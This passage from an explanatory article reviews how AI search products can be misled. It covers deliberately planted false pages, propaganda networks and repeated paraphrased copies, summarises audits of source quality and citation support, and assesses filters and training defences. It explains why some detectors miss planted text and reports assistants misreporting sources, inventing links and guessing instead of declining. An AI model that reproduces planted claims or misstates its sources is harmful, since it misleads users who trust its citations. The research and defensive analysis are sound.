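The protocol case differed from the programmer case because people had already written a great deal about AI and programming jobs. New articles on that subject had to compete for a place in the results and then in the answer, while the articles about the protocol had no competition because nobody else had written about it. The model also had no learned answer to contradict them, and Wu and colleagues had found that models follow a page more readily when they are unsure.

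The keyboard complicates this explanation, since nobody had written about it before either. But the questions were about which product to buy and how it compared with others, and there were plenty of pages about real keyboards. A false page's influence may depend on how much has been written that answers the question, rather than on how much has been written about the thing it describes. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't isolate a cause, because the subject, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

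In the Cornell test, one system's report recommended a Mexican restaurant in Austin, Texas, that doesn't exist, even though there are many pages about Mexican food in the city. The recommendation didn't contradict any of them, because a list of good restaurants can always include another, and no page would state that a particular invented restaurant isn't real. A false claim that a famous restaurant had closed would be easier to catch, because other pages would contradict it.

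A careful reader can sometimes learn from the fact that other pages are missing. Take Ray's invented Google update. Suppose that, after reading one blog post about it, someone thinks it equally likely to be real or invented, which is odds of 1. If Google announces 99 percent of its real updates, there is a 1 percent chance of finding no announcement for a real one. For an invented update, there is certainly no announcement. Finding none therefore changes the odds to

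1 × (0.01 / 1) = 0.01

or a probability of about 1 percent. ChatGPT's remark that the story didn't match Google's announcements was a step in this direction, although it still repeated the story.

The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for obscure subjects. Suppose only 30 percent of real village festivals have a second page about them. Finding no second page then lowers the odds that a festival is real from 1:1 to 0.7:1, or from 50 percent to about 41 percent. A product that refused to repeat anything with only one source would avoid repeating Germain's joke, but it would also leave out many true answers about small places, rare products and local events.

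A language model also has difficulty noticing missing evidence. If the claim were true, Google would have announced it, but the model's context contains the pages that the search found and doesn't show that an announcement is missing. To use that evidence, the model would have to work out where a true claim should appear, search there, and treat an empty result as a reason to doubt the claim.

### Errors that nobody planted

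Most false pages aren't experiments. In 2025 Ray asked Perplexity for news about search engines, and its answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". She recognised this as false, partly because Google hadn't named its core updates in years. Perplexity had cited machine-written articles on two marketing agencies' blogs, which described the update in detail as fact. By the time she wrote about it in Search Engine Journal in 2026, the story was on several websites, and ChatGPT and Google's AI products were still describing the update's supposed effect on search rankings. When she questioned a model further, it appeared to have information that the update had never happened.

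Ray suspects that one model invented the update and other sites copied it, using software that automatically collects and rewrites articles. Each copy gives an AI search tool another page to cite. Since models favour repeated text, this would be a serious form of the double counting described earlier. She didn't trace the copying from site to site, so her theory is plausible but unconfirmed. Ray knew the subject unusually well. Someone outside her field would have had little reason to doubt the answer, and one of her clients did send her false information from a similar blog.

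In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes, and uploaded two fake studies of it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Gemini, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity were soon treating it as real. The studies contained references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* that would have alerted almost any reader.

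Peer-reviewed papers then cited the fake studies. One journal issued a retraction notice after reporters from *Nature* contacted it. By then a model searching for evidence could have found the disease in a real journal, whose name would have made the disease more believable. In 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then a few days later said that it was real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

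*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them, so a cited work may not exist even if the paper citing it was published in a journal. The figures don't show how many of these references later reach an AI search answer, and an invented reference doesn't necessarily make a paper's conclusions false.

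### The dispute over the Pravda network

In 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots were repeating false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian propaganda websites. Academic researchers replied that chatbots cite such sites mostly because better coverage is missing.

If publishing a huge number of pages is enough to influence AI answers, the network's claims should appear even in answers about events that every major newspaper has covered. If the main cause is a lack of other reporting, the claims should appear mostly in answers about narrow stories that nobody else has covered, and become rarer once a newspaper or fact-checker writes about them.

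The result of an audit can therefore depend on the choice of questions. Auditors who ask about specific false stories from the network would find a higher error rate than auditors who ask general questions about the war in Ukraine, even if both tested the same chatbot on the same day. Reputable outlets never covered many of the false stories, since there was no real event to report, while there are plenty of good pages about the war in general. The result also depends on whether auditors count every citation of a Pravda site or only answers that present its claims as true, because a chatbot may cite a page to correct it.

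The experiment by Liu and colleagues fits the academic reply better, since their articles had little effect on topics that were already widely discussed. But they published only 27 articles on their three main topics, and a propaganda network can publish far more. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can deliberately choose topics that nobody else has covered, as Germain did with hot dogs. Blocking the network's known sites would stop them from filling the gap, but any other site could publish the next false page on the same question.

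## How often do AI search products rely on weak sources or misreport good ones?

A determined person can manipulate an AI search answer by planting pages. To find out how often answers go wrong on ordinary questions, researchers audit the products by sending in many questions, saving the answers and examining the cited pages. An audit can measure the quality of those sources or citation support, which is whether the sources back up the claims they are cited for. An answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

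In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched Google for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua". The AI overview said Paul had won. It cited several sources, but the only one that supported this claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. The overview repeated the post accurately, so the error came from relying on a poor source, and checking only whether the citation supported the claim would not reveal it.

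*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives an example of an overview misreporting a page it cited. The overview described Artemis II, a crewed NASA mission, as orbiting the Moon, but the page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

### How good are the cited sources?

Popular Science's *Why you shouldn't trust everything you find in an AI web search* reports that GPT-5 quoted reliable sources 71.4 percent of the time. The figure comes from *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025. The researchers asked each assistant about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. They worded each claim six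 ways, some as if from a user who wanted to check it and others as if from one who already believed it.

They rated the cited sites with Media Bias/Fact Check and classified others by type. Government and research sites counted as credible, social media as mixed, and known disinformation sites as low. Then they calculated

credibility rate = sources from credible sites / sources from all classified sites

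where "credible" means a rating of "mostly factual" or better.

Only 2.0 percent of GPT-5's sources came from sites with a low rating, so its rate of 71.4 percent doesn't mean that the other 28.6 percent were unreliable. The remaining 26.6 percent came from sites with a mixed rating or possibly no rating. The paper's main text excludes unrated sites from the calculation, but its appendix gives them the same score as mixed ones.

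GPT-5 still had the lowest credibility rate of the four. Perplexity reached 86.3 percent, Qwen Chat 80.0 and GPT-4o 75.2. GPT-5 also cited the most sources, about 20 per conversation compared with Perplexity's 6, which gives a bad source more chances to appear. Although 2 percent of GPT-5's sources had a low rating, 15 percent of its conversations cited at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5 percent of Perplexity's. The share of conversations is a better measure of how often users will encounter such sites, though an assistant may cite one in order to refute it.

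In 58 of its 600 conversations, GPT-5 switched to a mode that reasons before answering. Its credibility rate was 85.8 percent in those conversations and 69.8 percent in the rest. GPT-5 switches modes automatically based on the conversation, so the difference may come from the questions, the reasoning, or both.

Vykopal and colleagues chose subjects that attract misinformation, so their rates are probably worse than those for everyday questions. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network. If the five subjects drew equal numbers of citations, these would be about 2 percent of the citations on the war.

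All these ratings depend on what the auditors count as quality. *SourceBench* (2026), which compares 3,996 sources from 12 systems, also scores how recent a page is and how clearly it is laid out, so a well-designed page would gain some points even if its content were false.

### When every source is a stranger

Rating whole sites doesn't help evaluate Reddit Answers, Reddit's built-in AI search tool, because everything it cites comes from Reddit. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) examined which comments it chose. The researchers collected a year of posts from 20 communities where people ask for advice or support on subjects such as personal finance, health anxiety and the law. They used a model to condense the posts into 10,000 short queries and sent each one to Reddit Answers three times. They also downloaded the full threads the answers drew on, which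 contained 14.68 million comments, to compare the comments it used with those it left out.

Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and replied directly to the original post. On the pizza thread, this would have favoured the sensible explanation over the glue joke. But votes are a poor guide to accuracy. Goyal and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier ratings influenced later ones, so a comment may be prominent partly because people saw it first. Their audit didn't measure whether the chosen comments were right.

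The tool was also more likely to pick formal comments that told people what to do than comments about personal experience, and it removed much of the first person when it wrote its answer. That can turn one person's story, such as "I stopped taking it and felt fine", into medical advice, such as "you can stop taking it". A citation check could miss the change because both sentences are about the same thing.

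Most of the variation between the three runs came from the search stage, which returned different threads for the same query. When Grossman and colleagues ran Google queries twice under the same conditions, the two lists of sources had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini, compared with 0.78 for ordinary search. Small edits to a query, such as adding a question mark, also changed the overviews' sources more than they changed the ordinary results. An auditor who asks each question once can still get a good average over thousands of questions, but a reader who repeats one may see a different answer with different sources.

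### Do ordinary search results have better sources?

Whether weak sources are a reason to avoid AI Overviews depends on what the ordinary results offer. Three audits from 2026 measured both.

Xu and his co-authors sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines several expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Taken together, the ordinary results on the first page scored clearly lower than the overviews' sources, largely because half of the ordinary links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14 percent of the overviews' citations.

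Few people read the whole first page, however. The table shows the average scores when the researchers counted only the results nearest the top.

| Ordinary results counted | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The overviews' scores change slightly from row to row because each row uses only the queries with rated sites on both sides.)

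Someone who opens only the first result therefore sees a slightly more credible site than the average source of an overview. That difference, 0.037, is about a quarter of the difference between Reuters and *The New York Times*. The first ten results together are slightly less credible on average than an overview's sources. The scores cover only 60 percent of the overviews' citations and 49 percent of the ordinary links, and the overviews' advantage over the full page of results disappeared with one of three alternative rating systems.

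*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's AI overviews with the first five ordinary results for 3,611 health questions. The questions, sent to Google in September 2026, came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing models. Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions and cited fewer than half of the top five results. They drew more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more pages from hospitals and public bodies such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

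A program then checked each page for signs of quality, such as named authors with credentials, references, dates and a statement of who paid for the page. Google's ordinary results did better on four of six criteria and about equally well on the other two. All the differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. One might have expected a bigger advantage, because Google sets stricter standards for health pages than for most others.

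These criteria measure how openly a page presents itself, not whether it is right. Overviews whose sources scored higher on one group of the criteria were slightly less accurate and complete than other overviews, although the link was very weak. Agnoli and her co-authors suggest that commercial health sites and blogs often name their authors, which may be unrelated to whether their claims are true.

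The third audit used queries about what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Among sources with a credibility rating, 10.6 percent were questionable in the ordinary results, 11.4 percent in AI Overviews and 15.0 percent in Gemini. Only about half of the sources had a rating, so the difference between 10.6 and 11.4 percent means little.

Gemini's result may have been weaker because some popular publishers had opted out of its answers, leaving it with weaker pages to choose from. Across a wider set of questions, Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including *The New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. All 21 had used a website setting to tell Google not to use their pages for Gemini's answers. For the questions about politicians, Gemini relied more on Fandom, a collection of fan-written wikis,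 and on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. The audit used Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's developer service in December 2025, so the current app may behave differently.

The top few ordinary results therefore have at best a slight advantage over the overview in source quality. They have a clearer advantage on misreporting, because a link takes the reader to the page's own words. But none of the three audits tested whether people who read the ordinary results formed more accurate beliefs than people who read the overview.

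### Does the cited page support the answer?

Xu and his co-authors broke the overviews into 98,020 short factual claims, about 13 per overview, and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compare each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited. It found 11.0 percent of the claims unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0 percent of the claims. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources named. A cited page contradicted another 2.7 percent of the claims, and the sources disagreed with one another about another 1.4 percent.

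This is the study that Popular Science described as finding 11 percent of "results" unsupported. The difference between results and claims matters a great deal here. Every claim had support in only 41.9 percent of the overviews, so 58.1 percent of them contained at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims also cluster. If they were spread at random, the share of overviews without any would be roughly

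0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

or 22 percent. Some overviews are entirely sound, and a few are very bad: in 2.7 percent of them, fewer than half the claims had support.

The 11 percent may also be too high. The researchers couldn't read pages on social media, so a claim from a Facebook post would look unsupported. If all the doubtful claims in overviews citing such pages were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts caused a similar problem, because the cited pages had often changed before the researchers saved them. The checking seems to have worked well, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 model verdicts.

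Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claims that cited it, so steering AI overviews toward reputable sites would not by itself stop them from misreporting those sites.

### Forty-three percent or five?

Agnoli and her co-authors found much worse citation support in the health overviews they studied. After a correction, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7 percent of the statements with a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview's advice to keep the child awake appeared on none of the cited pages.

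The correction was necessary because their automatic checker, HallOumi, was too strict. It accepted 47.1 percent of the statements. On a sample of 100 that people also judged, it accepted 51 of the 67 that people considered supported (76.1 percent) and 3 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (9.1 percent). If s is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should accept

0.761 × s + 0.091 × (1 − s) = 0.471

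and solving for s gives 0.567. Because the correction rests on just 100 statements, it is uncertain, and the researchers give a range of 45.3 to 68.6 percent.

By the later audit's figures, about 43 percent of cited statements lacked support. In the earlier audit, the share was about 5 percent for health overviews, one of the lowest of any subject. Both audits examined the same Google feature, less than six months apart. Google may have changed it in between, but a change large enough to explain the gap seems unlikely, and the audits' methods differed in several ways.

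Agnoli and colleagues give the difference in questions as one possible reason for the gap. The earlier audit used trending searches and had only 74 health overviews, while the HealthBench questions are long and detailed, averaging 44 words. This can't be the main reason, though, because HallOumi accepted only 52.2 percent of the statements even on their simplest questions, compared with 46.3 percent on the most complex.

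How each study defined support probably matters more. Xu and his co-authors accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview backed it, even in broader or vaguer terms. The health audit checked each statement against its own citation. An overview that puts a link beside the wrong sentence would therefore do better under Xu's rule.

The size of the unit has an effect too. Suppose a sentence contains three facts, each with an 89 percent chance of support, and a checker accepts the sentence only if all three hold up. It will accept

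0.89³ ≈ 0.70

or 70 percent of such sentences, although the overview is exactly as faithful to its sources as before. The health audit divided its overviews into about seven statements each, many of which must have held more than one fact.

Neither rate covers factual claims without citations, which made up a further 20.8 percent of all statements in the health audit. Some overviews had no sources at all. This was true of 17.6 percent of overviews for the questions where a poor answer could do the most harm, compared with 6.4 percent for low-risk questions. Question length explains part of this difference. Among short questions, overviews without sources were rarer and less concentrated among the risky ones.

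ChatGPT and its competitors fall between these two results. In the audit by Vykopal and colleagues, the cited sources supported 84.5 percent of GPT-5's factual claims, 86.0 percent of Perplexity's and 74.1 percent of Qwen Chat's. Qwen Chat rarely cited low-rated sites, but when it did, about 60 percent of the factual claims in the answer relied on them, so counting its bad sources would understate the problem.

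### News answers graded by journalists

Automatic checkers compare an answer with its sources, but they can't easily tell whether it reports the news fairly. Journalists graded the answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages. They used questions a member of the public might ask, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" They assessed about 3,000 answers, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster.

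The journalists checked accuracy and sourcing, and whether each answer gave enough context or added opinions of its own. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing problems, which the EBU (2025) describes as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information. These figures overlap because an answer could have more than one kind of problem.

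The sourcing figure measures something closer to citation support than to source quality, because an answer that credits a claim to the wrong broadcaster has a sourcing problem even if that broadcaster is reliable. The figure also includes answers that gave no source, which the automatic audits count separately or leave out.

One product accounted for much of the overall result. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged

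(4 × 45 − 76) / 3 ≈ 35

percent. Most of Gemini's trouble was with sourcing. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72 percent of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the others. The headline figure of 45 percent therefore overstates the risk for someone who used ChatGPT at the time and understates it for someone who used Gemini.

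The share of answers with a problem also depends on how serious a problem must be to count. It rises from 45 to 81 percent when the graders' minor complaints are included. Both figures are correct, so critics and defenders of these products could each cite the one that suits them.

The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because AI assistants use their journalism and may take their audience. In the report, the EBU calls for publishers to have more control over whether and how assistants use their work. That doesn't make the grades unfair, and journalists are well placed to spot misreporting, but they may judge a missing credit to a news organisation more severely than a reader would.

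The assistants showed signs of improvement. In February 2025, the BBC found significant issues in 51 percent of answers to its questions. In the later study, the figure for BBC questions was 37 percent. The later study's overall figure of 45 percent is less comparable, since it comes from many broadcasters with different questions and languages. The two BBC figures are less than a year apart, and the assistants have changed a great deal since. The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study in 2026, so the rate for today's products is unknown.

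*We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review report on tests by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, found that paid chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than their free counterparts. An error rate measured on a free version may therefore be too high or too low for the paid one. In the tests, the tools had to identify and cite news content, and they often guessed when they should have declined to answer. Some made up links, and others cited copies of an article on other websites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not ensure that the company's chatbot cited the publisher correctly.

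### Good citations and good answers

The health audit could test whether answers with better citation support were also more accurate, because HealthBench comes with physician-written lists of what a good answer to each question should contain and which errors it should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. In earlier tests, it had agreed with individual physicians at least as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

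The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for missing information, with only 11 percent lost to incorrect statements. The scoring lists were designed for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer, so a short overview loses points for leaving things out. For questions about emergencies, 94.9 percent of the overviews told the user to get help with suitable urgency.

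Outright errors were less common but could be serious. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews made at least one of them. One such claim was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

Citation support had essentially no correlation with these grades (0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with sources, at 40.4 percent versus 39.2 percent for accuracy and completeness combined.

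Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. The cited pages may be outdated or incomplete, in which case repeating them faithfully wouldn't help. The model may also answer mostly from its learned knowledge, or write the answer first and then look for matching pages. These last two would be surprising, because in laboratory tests models readily followed pages that contradicted what they had learned. On a common health question, though, the pages and the model's learned knowledge will mostly agree, so the answer would look the same whichever it came from. Finding out would require comparing the model's answers with and without the search, which this audit didn't do.

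The audit didn't grade the ordinary results against the physicians' lists either, so it doesn't show whether a patient who skipped the overview and read the top five pages would have learned more or less. A patient who checked every citation in the overview would have caught many unsupported statements, but would have discovered a missing warning only if one of the cited pages included it.

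## Can software filter out unreliable text?

After its AI search summaries suggested putting glue on pizza, Google added a filter that kept satire and some user-generated content away from the model. Developers can also label the retrieved passages, train the model to weigh them differently, or check the finished answer. Every filter lets through some unreliable text and removes some reliable text, and the second error is easy to overlook because the removed text doesn't appear in the answer.

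Suppose a filter removes 90 percent of bad pages and 20 percent of good ones. Given 95 good pages and 5 bad ones, it removes an average of 4.5 bad pages and 19 good ones, so about four in five of the pages it discards are good.

The filter may still be worth having. It cuts the share of bad pages from 5 percent to 0.5 / 76.5, or about 0.7 percent. If a model reads five pages at random, the chance that at least one is bad drops from about 23 percent to 3 percent. Losing 19 good pages doesn't matter when dozens answer the question, but when only one does, the user has a one in five chance of losing the answer.

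### Blocking sites and ranking them down

The simplest filter is a list of sites that the system may not read. Zhang and colleagues had shown that one altered page could put an invented product into a research report. They then tried this filter on Co-STORM, the most susceptible of their three systems, running their 176 questions with and without a block on eight sites where the public can post or edit text. The block stops the manipulation by design, since text planted on a blocked site can't reach the model.

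The block's drawbacks are harder to measure. Without it, Co-STORM retrieved 12.5 pages per question, including 2.1 from the blocked sites. With the block, the system retrieved 10.2 because it didn't search for replacements, and its reports had about two fewer citations. A grading model scored the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

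Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but grades fell by only 0.04 points. They caution that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, so the loss of first-hand experience may barely affect them. That is plausible, though their measurements can't confirm it. A blocklist also misses editable sites that aren't on it and reputable sites that have been hacked.

A gentler option is to rank doubtful sites lower. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

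score = similarity × reliability

Suppose a forum thread has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, while a hospital's page has a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9. Multiplying similarity by weight gives the thread 0.45 and the hospital's page 0.63, so the hospital's page ranks first. If the thread were the only close match, it would still reach the model. This is better than blocking the thread if its information is right, but worse if it is wrong.

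On a collection of 120 health documents, the weights raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72, or from an average of 2.4 useful documents to 3.6. But this result depends on the assumption that a document's metadata shows which sources are weak. The geological software company that republished the satire about eating rocks, for example, would probably have had a fairly high weight.

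*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that uses feedback from users to learn how much weight to give each source. A source's weight rises when it contributes to a correct answer and falls when it contributes to an error. Nobody has to set the weights in advance, but users have to recognise wrong answers, so a persuasive false page could get a high weight if users believe it.

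### Looking for planted text

A finer filter would remove the planted text and keep the rest of the site. A language model could screen every search result for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase the number of times their systems call a model by 33 to 61 percent, or by 7 to 11 percent if it screened only user-generated content. The screening could also discard honest advice that mentions a brand.

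The researchers then tested a method that needs less computation, based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Some attacks on retrieval systems produce garbled text with high perplexity. The researchers compared 300 ordinary extracts from user-generated pages with 300 that contained a planted recommendation. Three versions of the method scored between 0.615 and 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

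The planted text was also more fluent than the real comments. A filter that discarded unusual text would therefore remove the real comments and keep the advertising. Reversing the filter would remove the better-written comments instead, and it would still make many mistakes.

Checking the finished reports for anomalies didn't work either. The attack had changed only a sentence or two, so a manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another. A real product also wouldn't have the clean report for comparison.

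### Labels on the passages

A system can also label a doubtful passage before passing it to the model. According to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024), software that produces such labels usually first detects signals such as bias, persuasion techniques or logical fallacies, and then combines them into a score, for which there is no standard scale. Programs that try to recognise fake news directly often do worse on new topics and on new ways of spreading falsehoods.

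Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, took the labels as given and trained models to use them, which they called credibility-aware generation. They graded each document as high, medium or low for relevance and date, and separately for its source. The label was the lower of the two grades:

credibility = min(relevance and date, source)

A recent, highly relevant article from a bad source would therefore get a low label. To create training examples, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a question, the labelled documents and the right answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They then trained smaller models on these explanations.

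One test used news quizzes in which three-quarters of the articles were machine-written fakes. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 20.4 percent of the questions correctly without labels and 31.5 percent with them. Training the model to use the labels raised that to 61.3 percent.

This result is old, and so are the models tested. The labels identified the fakes perfectly because the researchers had made the fakes themselves and rated their source as low. In other tests, a search model assigned the labels by relevance. Replacing those with perfect labels raised a trained model's score by an average of 14.4 percentage points on three sets of questions. Much of the benefit therefore depends on perfect labels, which a real system wouldn't have.

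ChatGPT did better on six of seven sets of questions when documents were labelled than when the low-rated ones were removed. The exception was a set about current events with many outdated articles, where it answered 76.9 percent of questions correctly with the low-rated articles removed and 67.3 percent with them only labelled.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, examined how wrong trust labels affect models. They gave models claims to check and evidence from sources labeled high or low trust, then swapped the labels without changing the text of the evidence. In their view, the evidence should decide the verdict, while the label should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence.

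Swapping a source's reliability label nearly always moved confidence and requests for evidence in the right direction. But it also changed 4 to 23 percent of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to half of those from a model trained for fact-checking. For example, a small model checked the claim that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members against the agency's website, which gave figures of 5,396 and 5,872. When the website's reliability label changed from high to low, the model's verdict changed from "supported" to "not enough information".

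That change is defensible because a less reliable page should leave a reader less sure. Su and colleagues accept that a system could reasonably withhold a verdict when its sources are weak. Reversals are harder to defend, because trusting the same evidence less gives a reason for doubt but no reason to believe the opposite. In the main test, 13 to 40 percent of the changes were reversals from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. For one model, about three-quarters of these reversals occurred when every trusted source lost its high label at once.

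One remedy is to train models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped ones, and reward them for giving the same verdict both times. Unlike most other methods, this one allows for wrong labels. In a model with 4 billion parameters, it reduced the number of verdicts that changed when the labels were swapped by 7 to 35 percent in four of six settings, but it had no detectable effect in a model with 8 billion.

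The label also has to come from somewhere the page's author can't edit. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim. If a model can't distinguish the system's labels from the page's text, the page's author could label it an official source.

### Training a model to discount repetition

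Other methods don't need anyone to supply credibility scores. Schuster and colleagues used one such method to weaken the effect of repetition, which had led models to favour a claim from social media over one from a government office. Telling models that repetition shouldn't count had usually not been enough, so they also trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models.

The training used two copies of the model, one frozen and one that learned. When each claim appeared once, the learning copy had to match the frozen copy's answer probabilities, so that it would keep its original preferences between sources. When one claim appeared twice, the learning copy had to match the probabilities that the frozen copy gave without the repetition. The training objective weighted the requirement about repetition four times as heavily as the other.

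The researchers then tested the trained model with a prompt telling it to consider credibility. Repeating a claim that had no source, against a government office's claim, had originally moved the model's answers by 45.9 points. Now it moved them by 9.55:

(45.9 − 9.55) / 45.9 = 0.792

so the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 percent. When nothing was repeated, the model's preference for the government's claim shrank from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which means that it kept about 72.5 percent of the original preference. The training had used only newspapers and private people as sources, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source that were new to it.

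The result is promising, but the task was narrow. The model had to choose between two answers in plain tables, and every repetition was an exact copy, which Schuster and colleagues acknowledge simple software could have deleted. They don't know whether the method would work in more realistic settings. The method also preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, even if that ranking is poor.

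### When the good page never arrives

On the web, copies of a claim are often paraphrased, and they can crowd better pages out of the results. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this with questions that take several steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. The models could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times and saw three results each time. Eight paraphrased copies of a false claim overturned 58 to 73 percent of the answers the models had previously got right, although the passage with the right answer was still in the collection.

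The copies did most of their harm before the models compared any passages, because they filled the top results and the models stopped searching as soon as a passage stated an answer. When the models retrieved the passage with the right answer, eight copies misled them 25 to 34 percent of the time, about as often as one copy did. When they didn't retrieve it, eight copies misled them 70 to 85 percent of the time. The questions on which a model finds the right passage may be easier, but the gap is large.

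A filter that compares the retrieved passages can't recover one that the search never returned. The table shows how several methods did with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when there were eight false copies. Even without the copies, most of the models tested answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly.

| Method | Correct answers lost to the false claim | All questions answered correctly |
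|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.0% | 4.7% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 63.0% | 4.8% |
| Merging pages built on the same template | 59.4% | 5.8% |
| Removing clusters of similar passages (TrustRAG) | 22.8% | 9.4% |
| Debate over the passages (MADAM-RAG) | 48.4% | 2.8% |
| EchoSpec training | 28.9% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec training and TrustRAG | 12.8% | 19.0% |

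Removing near-duplicates failed because the false copies were paraphrases. TrustRAG removed many of them, but that doesn't supply the right answer, so the model still got few questions right. TrustRAG was also much weaker against one or three copies, perhaps because so few passages hardly form a cluster.

EchoSpec instead trains the model to keep searching. The researchers made versions of the Wikipedia collection in which they added copies of a true claim, added copies of a false one, or rewrote or deleted the decisive passage. Because they copied both true and false claims, and kept the wording the same except for the answer, the model couldn't learn to recognise falsehood from style or the number of copies. A larger model, given a list of which articles to look for, produced examples of good searches, and the smaller model was trained on them. In further training, the smaller model got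 the full reward for a right answer only if it had found the decisive passage.

The method needs no credibility scores, but during training someone has to know which passage settles each question. Many questions, such as which restaurant is best, have no such passage. The method also depends heavily on the larger model's examples. When the small model produced its own examples, the false claim displaced 51.5 percent of its correct answers.

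A single page can also lead an agent to stop searching too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) took a collection that contained the true records and added one plausible document that gave a direct but wrong answer. Deep-research agents did not consistently check the true records before answering.

If the search returns conflicting pages, the system could report the disagreement. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can have good citation support even if its sources all depend on one another or it ignores a conflict between them. The paper therefore proposes evaluating the whole search. But reporting every conflict could make bad advice, such as putting glue on pizza, look like a legitimate alternative.

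### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when the evidence is poor. Ordinary training discourages this because a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, while a guess might be right. Yang, Zeng and Li trained a model with this scoring and tested it on questions after deleting the passage that determined the answer. Within 100 training steps, the share of these questions it declined fell from 47 percent to between 3 and 14 percent.

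EchoSpec changes the reward. In simplified form, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering pays on average when

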